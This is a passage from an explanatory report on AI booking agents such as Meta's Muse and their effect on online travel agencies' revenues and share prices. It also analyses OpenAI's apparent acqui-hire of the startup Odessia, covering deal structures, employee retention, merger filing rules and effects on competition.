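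4. Duffel's agency issues the ticket. In most cases the airline is the merchant of record.
5. Duffel watches for cancellations and offers changes inside Muse. If that fails, one of its staff takes over, at any hour.

Meta is responsible for making sure users understand the fare rules before they pay. Muse can also use an airline's own website in its browser, and prompts the user to handle any logins.

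Meta is therefore selling flights without being a travel agency. Domin said Duffel appeals to companies that want to offer travel without becoming online travel agencies. Duffel holds agency accreditations in several countries and negotiates with suppliers itself.

Neither company has said what Meta earns on a flight. At launch Muse had no advertising, and Meta was still exploring how to make money from purchases. Meta charged heavy users $20 or $100 a month but expected the free version to be enough for most people. A year at $20 a month comes to $240, about what an agency with Booking's take rate earns on $1,700 of travel.

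When Muse launched, Duffel offered only flights, with hotel rooms to follow. The Hotel Blueprint's *Expedia Stock Fall on Muse* (2026) cites a Skift report that Muse found rooms by opening sites such as Expedia and Hotels.com in its browser, though Meta has not confirmed this. If Muse booked on those sites, Expedia still collected its commission and lost only the chance to show the traveller an advertisement.

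On 22 September Expedia announced a closer arrangement, in which Americans would soon be able to describe a stay to Muse and see Expedia's hotels, with prices, availability and cancellation terms. Expedia gave no launch date. Trade reports add that guests will pay inside Muse and that Expedia will remain the merchant of record, but The Hotel Blueprint points out that Expedia's announcement does not use that term or describe the payment in detail. It is also unclear what Expedia pays Meta, whether Expedia's usual commissions from hotels apply, and which company keeps the customer's data. If the trade reports are right, the deal is a referral in which the guest never leaves the chat and Expedia still does most of an agency's work.

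### Three share-price reactions

Investors have traded travel agencies' shares on news about AI agents. The shares jumped on 5 March, when OpenAI retreated from Instant Checkout. They fell in September as Muse spread and, by one account, fell again when Davidson announced the Odessia deal. Press reports often mix intraday and closing moves, so the table separates them.

| News | Company | During trading | At the close |
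|---|---|---|---|
| Instant Checkout retreat, 5 March | Expedia | Up more than 12% | Up 13.7% |
| | Booking Holdings | Up 8% | Up 8.5% |
| | Tripadvisor | Up 5% | Up 2.3% |
| Muse, 23 September | Expedia | Down 7% | Down 7.7% |
| | Airbnb | Down 6% | Down 7.6% |
| | Booking Holdings | Down 5% | Down 5.1% |
| Odessia, 10 November | Expedia | Down as much as 5% | Not reported |
| | Airbnb | Down about 3.5% | Not reported |
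| | Booking Holdings | Down as much as 3% | Not reported |

The March intraday figures come from Reuters' *Online travel stocks rise after report that OpenAI to scale back* (2026). The closing figures come from a table published with Webull's *Booking, Expedia, Travelzoo, Tripadvisor Shares Soar As OpenAI Steps Back* and match a later version of the Reuters story. Tripadvisor's gain more than halved before the close, so the reported gain can depend heavily on the time of day.

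*Travel Booking Stocks Tumble as Muse Threatens to Bypass Them* (Moadel, 2026) reported the share price falls linked to Muse during trading, and The Hotel Blueprint collected the closing prices. The Odessia figures have much weaker support. 林 is the only source for them and gives no closing prices, and no financial news service appears to have reported the falls. The figures are plausible, but the shares may have recovered before the market closed.

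Falls of this size are also common. StockStory's *Expedia (EXPE) Stock Trades Down, Here Is Why* (2026) counted 21 moves of more than 5% in Expedia's shares over the year to September, or about one trading day in 12. StockStory's *Expedia, Booking, and Airbnb Shares Plummet, What You Need To Know* (2026) attributed a 4.6% fall one morning in July to President Trump declaring the Iran ceasefire over.

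In the week before the Odessia news, Expedia's shares were up 8.2% during trading on 4 November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Expedia Surges 8.2% in a Single Session to $319.57* (2026). That evening the company gave a fourth-quarter forecast whose midpoint was slightly below what analysts expected, and the next day the shares fell about 12%. Management's reasons for the forecast included conflict abroad, the American midterm elections and the timing of a sale, according to EconoTimes' *Expedia CEO Says AI Agents Have Yet to Change Booking Habits* (2026). When the Odessia news came three trading days later, some investors may still have been selling because of the forecast.

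The usual way to isolate the effect of one piece of news on a company's shares is to subtract the same-day change in similar companies' shares, so the result depends on which companies are used. Moadel reports that a fund of large American consumer companies was down 2% on the morning of 23 September, which leaves about five percentage points of Expedia's 7% fall to explain. StockStory reports that consumer internet companies opened 4.9% lower that day, which leaves about two. But many of those companies run marketplaces that Muse could also bypass, so their shares may have fallen for the same reason, and subtracting that fall would hide part of the effect.

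It is not even clear when investors began reacting to Muse. Expedia's shares fell 7.3% during trading on the day Muse launched, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Expedia Drops 7.3%, Shedding $2.3 Billion in One Session* (2026), which gives no cause. StockStory reported another drop, of 4.4%, on 22 September and attributed it to Muse's rise to the top of the app stores. Investors may have started reacting two weeks before the day most coverage focused on.

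A comparison over several weeks gives better evidence that investors worry about AI. By 13 February 2026, Booking's shares had lost 22% since the start of the year and Expedia's 16%, while Marriott's had gained 14% and Hilton's 12%, according to EMARKETER's *Travel stocks split as AI reshapes the booking funnel*. A fall in demand for travel would have hurt the hotel groups too. Investors seem to have expected companies with their own rooms and loyalty programmes to benefit more from AI than companies that sell other people's rooms.

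No one knows how much the agencies might lose. StockStory reports a scenario from Mandeep Singh and William Tong, two analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence, in which AI agents take 5% to 10% of the business in travel, ride-hailing and delivery, and the combined loss of revenue could exceed $5 billion. The same percentages of Booking's and Expedia's combined 2024 revenue come to between $1.9 billion and $3.7 billion, so other companies would bear a good part of the loss. The analysts did not predict that agents would take that much business.

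### How the travel companies have responded

Expedia has chosen to work with several AI companies. Besides its ChatGPT app and the Muse agreement, it has a partnership with Google in AI Mode. Its chief technology officer, Ramana Thumu, told The Information that Expedia wants its app to be as easy as possible for AI agents to use. According to Hospitality Net's *Expedia Group outlines strategies for OpenAI partnership, highlights B2B strength*, chief executive Ariane Gorin told investors in 2025 that one priority in working with OpenAI was making sure Expedia's brands appeared in conversations and were described accurately.

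This fits how Expedia already makes money. It runs a large business supplying rooms and flights to other brands' travel sites, and Ehsan reports that revenue from this business grew 23% in the latest quarter. An AI company is another such customer. Expedia has also announced AI components that partners can use to build travel products under their own names.

Expedia can also let agents in without losing much revenue, because little of it comes from advertising. Amazon, which earns a lot from advertisements on its shopping pages, blocked Muse from its site. Sponsored listings serve no purpose when software does the shopping. Expedia earns $123 on an average $1,000 of travel. Only about $10 of that comes from advertising, and Expedia would still collect the rest if an agent made the booking.

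In November Expedia described its traffic from AI agents as small but "high intent", meaning that these visitors are likely to buy, according to PYMNTS's *Expedia Says Travelers Plan With AI Agents but Book Direct* (2026). Gorin told CNBC that agents had not yet changed how customers book but could eventually compete with Expedia. At its partner conference, Expedia said that 70% of travellers would rather book with a trusted travel company than a chatbot, according to Hospitality Net's *AI at Explore 2026* (2026).

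Booking Holdings has been choosier. Booking.com has an app in ChatGPT, but Ehsan writes that the group stayed out of Muse and argues that this protects its direct business. Joining would help Meta learn how people shop for travel, which Meta could later use to bypass its partners. Booking loses little business by staying out for now, since language models bring in "significantly below one percent" of its room nights.

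Booking Holdings' position is less strict than Ehsan suggests. On 30 October its subsidiary Agoda announced that Muse users in Singapore could book Agoda's hotels and manage their itineraries through the agent. DMC Finder's *No, Booking Won't Be the Plumbing for OpenAI's Agents*, an opinion piece, describes Booking's chief executive, Glenn Fogel, as content for AI agents to be a paid channel, like search advertising, while believing that Booking's own agents will be better. Skift (2026) reported in March that his finance chief saw barely any risk of language models cutting Booking out.

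In October 2025, Airbnb decided not to integrate with ChatGPT yet. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said OpenAI's product was not "quite ready", because Airbnb verifies users' identities in several steps. The Information reported that he expected to join eventually, but wanted Airbnb's app to be almost self-contained inside the chat. The identity checks are a real obstacle, since hosts often let strangers into their own homes. But Chesky also said he wanted Airbnb to become a "one-stop shop for travel", which would make it compete with ChatGPT to be the place where people start planning.

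Ixigo, an Indian travel company, is trying hardest to keep its customers away from ChatGPT. Skift (2026) reported in May that Ixigo's co-chief executive said he had rebuilt the company's app from scratch to compete with ChatGPT. Selling through its own app gives Ixigo full control of the customer relationship, but it also has to persuade people to open a separate app when they already have an assistant on their phones.

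### Whether agents will replace the agencies

AI agents could reduce online travel agencies' commissions by booking directly with hotels. People use these agencies because comparing dozens of hotels is tedious, but an AI agent can do it for them. It can check the agency's price, find the same room on the hotel's website and book whichever is cheaper. Goldman Sachs warned in September that agents threaten industries that profit from "customer passivity", in Moadel's paraphrase of its note. Travel agencies earn some of their commissions from people who would have booked directly if it had been easier.

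Large hotel chains have an incentive to let AI companies connect to their loyalty programmes and booking systems, because each guest who books that way saves them a commission. Skift (2026) reported that, by February, plans by Wyndham and Marriott to work with AI agents were already putting pressure on Booking.

The agencies' best protection is the hotels that are harder for AI companies to connect to. Truist, an American bank, estimates that only about 10% of Booking's room nights come from the biggest global hotel brands. A family-run guesthouse may have no system that gives an AI company live prices, so an AI agent looking for a room there would still need Booking. Ira Vouk, founder of the AI Hospitality Alliance, told PhocusWire that only Google has solved the problem of connecting to hotels' rates and availability.

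However, the summary at the top of Ehsan's article turns the estimate into a claim that about 90% of Booking's room nights come from independent hotels that agents cannot bypass directly. That goes too far, because the 90% must include smaller chains, and many independent hotels have websites where guests can book. An agent with a browser, such as Muse, can fill in the same forms as a person. It would be slow and would sometimes fail, but agents are improving quickly.

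Airbnb seems better protected because, Moadel argues, its listings can't be booked anywhere else. This is true of many homes, but some, such as Sonder's apartments, have also been bookable elsewhere. Investors didn't give Airbnb much credit for its listings on 23 September, when its shares fell almost as far as Expedia's.

Travellers do need reliable information and a person who can sort out a problem, as Gorin says in Expedia's defence, but other companies can provide both. Meta hired Duffel to issue tickets and look after passengers, and left most of the payments with the airlines. An AI company that wants to sell flights still needs an accredited intermediary with a support team, but it can choose a specialist that most travellers have never heard of. The same may become true of hotels once Duffel or a competitor offers enough rooms.

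Still, the agencies have time. Muse reached 560,000 daily users within 11 days, according to Ehsan. That is a fast start, but a large travel site has a much bigger audience, and only some of Muse's users were booking trips. Truist lowered its price targets for Booking's and Expedia's shares because of Muse, but called the effect of AI agents on the agencies' share of bookings "highly uncertain". In March, Richard Clarke of Bernstein thought OpenAI's retreat would let the agencies keep reaching customers through AI platforms, according to Reuters' *Online Travel Stocks Jump After Report That OpenAI to Scale Back*.

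Over the next few years, the agencies are more likely to lose much of their profit than their bookings. If most people start planning in ChatGPT or Muse, the owners of those assistants can charge agencies more for referrals. In the $1,000 example, raising the referral fee from $44 to $100 would cut what the agency keeps from $96 to $40. Booking could turn down some of these referrals because most of its consumers come to it directly. A smaller agency that pays to attract nearly all its customers would have to accept the higher fee.

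## What OpenAI bought

Davidson says that OpenAI acquired Odessia, but a startup can be sold in several ways. OpenAI may now own the booking software, supplier contracts and customer records, or it may own none of these and simply employ Davidson. In the latter case, Odessia's investors might not have got their money back.

### How an acqui-hire works

The most thorough way to acquire a startup is to buy all its shares. It then becomes a subsidiary and keeps its contracts, debts and legal obligations. Cooley GO's *Acqui-Hire Basics*, a law firm's guide for founders, recommends this where possible, because founders who sell only the assets or the team still have a company to close down.

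A buyer can also purchase selected assets, such as the code and the brand, and offer jobs to the people it wants. The old company keeps everything else, pays its creditors from the sale money, and gives its shareholders what is left.

If the buyer wants only the people, it doesn't have to buy the startup's shares or assets. Chief Executive's *The Art Of The Acqui-Hire* describes a deal in which the buyer pays the startup for permission to approach its employees and for releasing those who accept a job. The payment may also cover what Cooley GO calls a "defensive" licence to the startup's technology. The buyer may not plan to use the code, but the licence is meant to prevent a lawsuit if its new employees build something similar.

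AI companies have used this last structure for some large deals. *The Rise of the Pracquisition* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes how Microsoft hired almost all the staff of the startup Inflection AI in March 2024. Microsoft paid about $620 million for a licence and $30 million for a waiver of legal claims over the hiring, and Inflection continued as an independent company. Google made a similar $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI, and some of Google's AI staff said they didn't know what the company would do with the technology it had licensed.

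California law makes it easy for employees to leave a startup, so a buyer could hire them without paying the company. For *Acqui-hiring*, Coyle and Polsky (2013) interviewed founders, investors and lawyers and concluded that the main reason buyers still pay is social. People in Silicon Valley disapprove of founders who walk out on their investors and admire those who sell a company. Sequoia had taken a chance on Davidson, so he had good reason to want a deal that treated Sequoia fairly.

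### Who gets the money

Venture investors usually hold preferred shares with a liquidation preference, which lets them take back their investment when the company is sold, before founders and employees get anything. They can instead give up that right and take their percentage of the price, which pays them more if the price is high.

The example below uses Odessia's $6 million, but every other number is invented. In it, the investors own 20% of the company, the founder 65% and the employees 15%. The company has no debts or spare cash, and the buyer will spend $20 million in total.

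| How the buyer spends $20 million | Investors | Founder's shares | Employees' shares | Pay for the people it hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it on the company's shares | $6m | $11.4m | $2.6m | Nothing extra |
| $8m on the shares and $12m on pay | $6m | $1.6m | $0.4m | $12m |
| $3m for a release and $17m on pay | $3m | Nothing | Nothing | $17m |

In the top row, 20% of the price would be only $4 million, so the investors would take their $6 million back instead. They would make a profit only if the price of the shares went above $30 million. Buying all the assets for the same price would give everyone the same amounts, since the old company would distribute the money in the same order.

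The buyer spends the same amount in every row, but an employee who owns 1% of the company and doesn't get a job offer receives $175,000 in the top row, $25,000 in the middle one and nothing in the last.

Real acqui-hires look more like the lower two rows. Cooley GO says that most of the price typically goes to employee packages, and that in many deals investors get back less than they invested. The National Law Review warns of a conflict of interest, since founders often sit on the board that approves the split. Tax can give a founder a reason to prefer payment for shares instead, because the US usually taxes profits on shares more lightly than pay. But the lower rate applies only to shares held for more than a year, and Davidson says he founded Odessia less than a year before the sale.

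Coyle and Polsky found no settled rule for dividing the money in 2013, but predicted that investors would come to expect their money back. When Amazon hired Adept AI's founders and much of its engineering team in 2024, Adept's investors did get their money back. They had put in $414 million and, according to Hutchinson, recovered only that amount.

Buyers often set the price per employee. A Cooley GO guide from January 2022 gives a range of a few hundred thousand dollars to $2 million each, or roughly $3 million to $18 million for nine people. AI companies have since begun paying far more for the people they most want, so the upper figure could be much too low for OpenAI.

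Sequoia and the other investors may also have got some of their money back from Odessia's remaining cash. If eight employees cost $250,000 each a year, the company would have spent about $2 million on them in its first year, so much of the $6 million could still have been left in November.

### Whether the contracts and accreditation pass to OpenAI

If OpenAI bought Odessia's shares, the supplier contracts would normally stay in force, because Odessia would still be a party to them. But many contracts have a change-of-control clause, which lets the other party end the contract when the company gets a new owner. A hotel wholesaler that supplied Odessia as a startup might want different terms once OpenAI owned it. In an asset sale, Odessia would have to transfer each contract, often with the supplier's consent. If OpenAI paid only for a release, it would get none of the contracts.

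Accreditation is harder to pass on, because IATA's standard agreement with travel agencies forbids them to transfer it. A buyer can keep it by acquiring the whole agency, but the agency has to give notice of the change, and IATA can review whether it still qualifies. So OpenAI could have kept the accreditation that Odessia reportedly held only by buying the company and continuing to run it as a travel agency.

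OpenAI could apply for its own accreditation or have a company such as Duffel issue the tickets, as Meta does. It already works with Expedia and Booking.com, which list far more hotels than a startup could have signed up in a few months. OpenAI therefore probably did not buy Odessia for its contracts and accreditation.

A share purchase would also settle two questions the closure left open for customers. Odessia, now owned by OpenAI, would still hold their records and would still have to keep any promises it had made about trips they had booked. After an asset sale or a release, those promises would normally remain with the old company, which might have no staff left to fulfill them.

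### OpenAI's other purchases

OpenAI has bought startups for their technology as well as their people. Bellan (2026) reports in *OpenAI to acquire the team behind executive coaching AI tool Convogo* that Convogo was the company's ninth acquisition in a year. In nearly all of these deals, either OpenAI absorbed the product or the product shut down. The table compares Odessia with four of them.

| Company and date | People joining OpenAI | Technology | Product |
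|---|---|---|---|
| Roi, a personal finance app, October 2025 | The chief executive, one of four staff | No plans announced | Closed |
| Software Applications, October 2025 | The whole team, about a dozen | To become part of ChatGPT | OpenAI planned to build its features into ChatGPT |
| Convogo, January 2026 | The three founders | Not included | Closed |
| Ona, June 2026 | The team, once the deal closed | To become part of Codex | Support for customers continued until closing |
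| Odessia, November 2026 | Davidson; nobody else confirmed | No plans announced | Closed at once |

Software Applications made Sky, an assistant for Macs that could see what was on the screen and use other apps. OpenAI (2025) announced that it would bring Sky's "deep macOS integration and product craft" into ChatGPT and hire the whole team. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Acquires AI Startup Founded by Former Apple Employees* (2025) reports that the team had roughly a dozen people.

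OpenAI was even more specific about what it wanted from Ona. It said that Ona's technology would let its Codex agent work inside a customer's own cloud, and that Ona had helped two million developers. Ona promised to honour its commitments to customers until the deal closed. Its founder wrote that he had not been thinking about a sale three months earlier. If OpenAI can move that fast on a much more complicated purchase, Davidson could easily have relaunched Odessia in October without expecting to sell it.

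Convogo is a much closer match for Odessia. The Decoder's *Convogo's founders join OpenAI to close the gap between AI potential* reported that Convogo's founder announced the deal on LinkedIn. OpenAI commented through a spokesperson. The product closed, although Convogo said thousands of coaches had used it. A source told Bellan that OpenAI paid entirely in its own shares. OpenAI could easily have paid for Odessia the same way, but nobody has reported that it did.

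Roi may be an even closer parallel. Bellan lists it among the companies that closed as "the team" joined OpenAI, but TechCrunch reported at the time of the sale that only the chief executive, Sujith Vishwajith, was moving. OpenAI therefore appears to have made a one-person acqui-hire before, and Davidson may be the only person from Odessia who now works there.

### Whether "acqui-hire" is the right label

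The acqui-hire label is consistent with Davidson's announcement. In the usual legal sense, which Hutchinson follows, an acqui-hire is an acquisition of the whole company. OpenAI could therefore have acquired Odessia, as Davidson said, to hire its staff, as the press says.

The evidence fits the label well. Odessia stopped serving customers immediately, and OpenAI spoke only about Davidson and announced no travel product. When OpenAI bought Sky and Ona, by contrast, it explained how it would use their technology. OpenAI could be keeping quiet about an unreleased product, but then it would have had less reason to close a working service before the replacement was ready.

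The best argument against the label is that, besides its team, Odessia had working software that tens of thousands of people had tried, and agreements with suppliers. But OpenAI doesn't need help finding users for ChatGPT, and the software may have been easy to replace. If Davidson really could do 40 hours of work in two with AI agents, OpenAI could rebuild the software quickly with its own agents and had less reason to pay for the code.

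The deal was probably an acqui-hire. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI bought the shares, bought some assets or paid for a release. Riehl reports a statement on Odessia's website that the company "has been acquired", which suggests that OpenAI bought the company itself, but founders use "acquired" loosely. People called the Convogo deal an acquisition even though OpenAI took none of the technology.

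### Whether acquired employees stay

A company that buys a startup for its employees can lose them, since they are free to resign. In the working paper *Organizational Mismatch*, Kim (2020) used US Census records to measure how often this happens. The sample covers 230,000 workers from 3,700 high-tech startups acquired between 1990 and 2011. Kim compared them with regular hires who joined the same buyers in the same year, matching the two groups by earnings, age and gender.

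In the first year after the acquisition, 34% of the acquired workers left, compared with 12% of the ordinary hires. The gap narrowed later because people who disliked the new job had already left. Kim's estimates of the gap range from 8 to 22 percentage points, depending on the period and the method.

Kim's explanation is that acquired workers, unlike ordinary hires, did not choose their employer. To test this, he scored each company by how many of its former employees had left for startups instead of established firms. Acquired workers were more likely to leave when their startup had scored higher than the buyer. A similar difference between old and new employers had no significant effect on ordinary hires. Higher earners were also more likely to leave, which makes the losses more expensive.

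The records do not show whether people resigned or lost their jobs. Kim excluded anyone who stayed with the buyer for less than two quarters, to remove people it never really took on. Kim found that those who left later were about as likely to become unemployed as ordinary hires who left.

*Acquired employees versus hired employees* (Ng and Stuart, 2022) found the same pattern in a separate collection of more than 30 million résumés. Acquired employees left at a much higher rate than similar people whom the buyers had hired directly. The difference was larger for senior staff and people with advanced degrees, and departures were most common in executive, technical, business development and sales roles, all groups a buyer would most want to keep.

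If Odessia's eight other team members all moved to OpenAI and left at the same rate as the acquired workers in Kim's sample, nearly three would leave in the first year, compared with about one of eight ordinary hires. But the startups in the sample averaged more than 60 acquired workers, and many buyers wanted a product more than a team. At a company of nine, people would probably have more say in whether to move. OpenAI may also feel less foreign to startup employees than an old industrial company would.

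Kim's main results exclude founders because they usually help decide on the sale, but founders still affect whether other employees stay. *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (Kim 2024), the published version of the study, found a smaller retention gap between acquired and ordinary hires when the founders remained together, when the employees had been at the startup longer, and when the buyer kept the startup separate. Odessia had one founder, who is staying with travel. But its team had worked there for less than a year, though their time with Davidson at Sonder might have the same effect as longer tenure.

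Buyers try to keep acquired employees by spreading out their pay. These employees typically receive shares that become theirs over three or four years, as Kim describes. Someone whose $2 million in shares vested evenly over four years would give up $1.5 million by leaving after one year. OpenAI has not disclosed whether Davidson has such an agreement.

### When a deal needs a merger filing

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies must notify the US competition authorities before large purchases of shares or assets and then usually wait 30 days. In 2026 the basic threshold is $133.9 million. A purchase at that price would work out to nearly $15 million for each of the nine people.

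A deal worth between $133.9 million and $535.5 million requires a filing only if the companies are also large enough. Generally, one must have at least $267.8 million in annual sales or assets and the other at least $26.8 million. OpenAI easily meets the higher figure. Odessia had raised only $6 million and almost certainly fell short of the lower one, so OpenAI could probably have paid several hundred million dollars for it without notifying the authorities.

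Most startup purchases are far below these levels. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied purchases that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft made between 2010 and 2019 without having to report them. About 65% cost less than $25 million, and more than half involved companies with fewer than ten employees, according to *Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2023).

A buyer can avoid a filing on a much larger deal by hiring the team and taking a licence. Cornerstone Research's *Acquihires and Labor Markets* explains that such deals typically involve no purchase of shares or assets, so they generally don't trigger the filing rules. Speed is another attraction, since ordinary acquisitions involve long checks on the company and regulatory waiting times.

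The authorities can investigate a deal even if nobody had to report it. The FTC opened inquiries into Microsoft's deal with Inflection and Amazon's with Adept, though Hutchinson writes that both appear to have stalled since the change of president. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority treated Microsoft's hiring from Inflection as a merger and then cleared it.

Ona's sale depended on regulatory approvals, but no one has mentioned any for Odessia's. Ona's sale may have been large enough to require a US filing, although the approvals could also have been needed in another country.

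### Whether such deals harm competition

Critics worry that large companies buy startups to stop them becoming rivals. In the drug industry, researchers found that 5.3% to 7.4% of acquisitions appear to have been such "killer acquisitions". Defenders of acqui-hires say the buyer only wants the staff. When Facebook bought the file-sharing service Drop.io in 2010, for example, it closed the product and gave the chief executive a new job.

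Benkert and colleagues argue that a purchase can do harm even if the startup would never have competed with the buyer. In their model, two rival companies discover a startup one after the other, and the first may buy it just to keep the team away from the second. Benkert and colleagues call this talent hoarding.

In an example with invented numbers, two rival companies each earn $100 million, and a startup is worth $10 million by itself. The company that finds the startup first is a poor match for its team and would earn only $107 million with it, or $97 million after paying $10 million for the startup. If there is a 50% chance that the rival is a good match and would use the team to cut the first company's earnings to $90 million, doing nothing is worth only $95 million on average. The first company therefore buys the startup, even though it and the startup earn $107 million together instead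 of the $110 million they would have earned apart.

In this example, hoarding is profitable if the rival has more than a 30% chance of being a good match. Banning acqui-hires would not necessarily help, because it would also stop the purchases that put a team where it is most useful. According to the paper, a ban is most likely to help consumers when good matches are neither very rare nor very common.

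Another worry is that an acquisition can hold down wages, but that seems unlikely here. Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke show in *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power* that a company may buy a startup to eliminate the main competitor for its specialised workers, who then have less power to negotiate higher pay. People who can build AI agents have plenty of other employers to choose from, and Odessia employed hardly any of them.

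Talent hoarding is more plausible, since Meta had launched Muse two months earlier and could also have used a founder who knew hotels and had just built an AI travel agent. But there is no evidence that Meta or anyone else was bidding for Davidson, and OpenAI has an obvious use for him. Removing Odessia itself from the market did little damage to competition because tens of other trip planners were still operating.

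The main reply to the critics is that founders and investors need someone to sell to. Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, argues in *Exits, Investments and the Start Up Experience* (Engine, 2023) that a stock market listing is out of reach for many companies. If acquisitions became much harder, investors would have less reason to fund startups, including those that might later challenge the large companies. Sequoia would probably have been more reluctant to back a founder without a settled idea if it could make money only if he built another company big enough to list.

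This reply works best when the buyer pays for the whole company, because everyone who owns shares then has a claim on the price. It is weaker when most of the money goes to the people who join the buyer. Hutchinson considers the newer hire-and-license deals more efficient because the buyer spends less on people it doesn't want. But an employee who accepted a lower salary in return for shares took the same kind of risk as the investors, and she may get nothing if the buyer hires only her boss.
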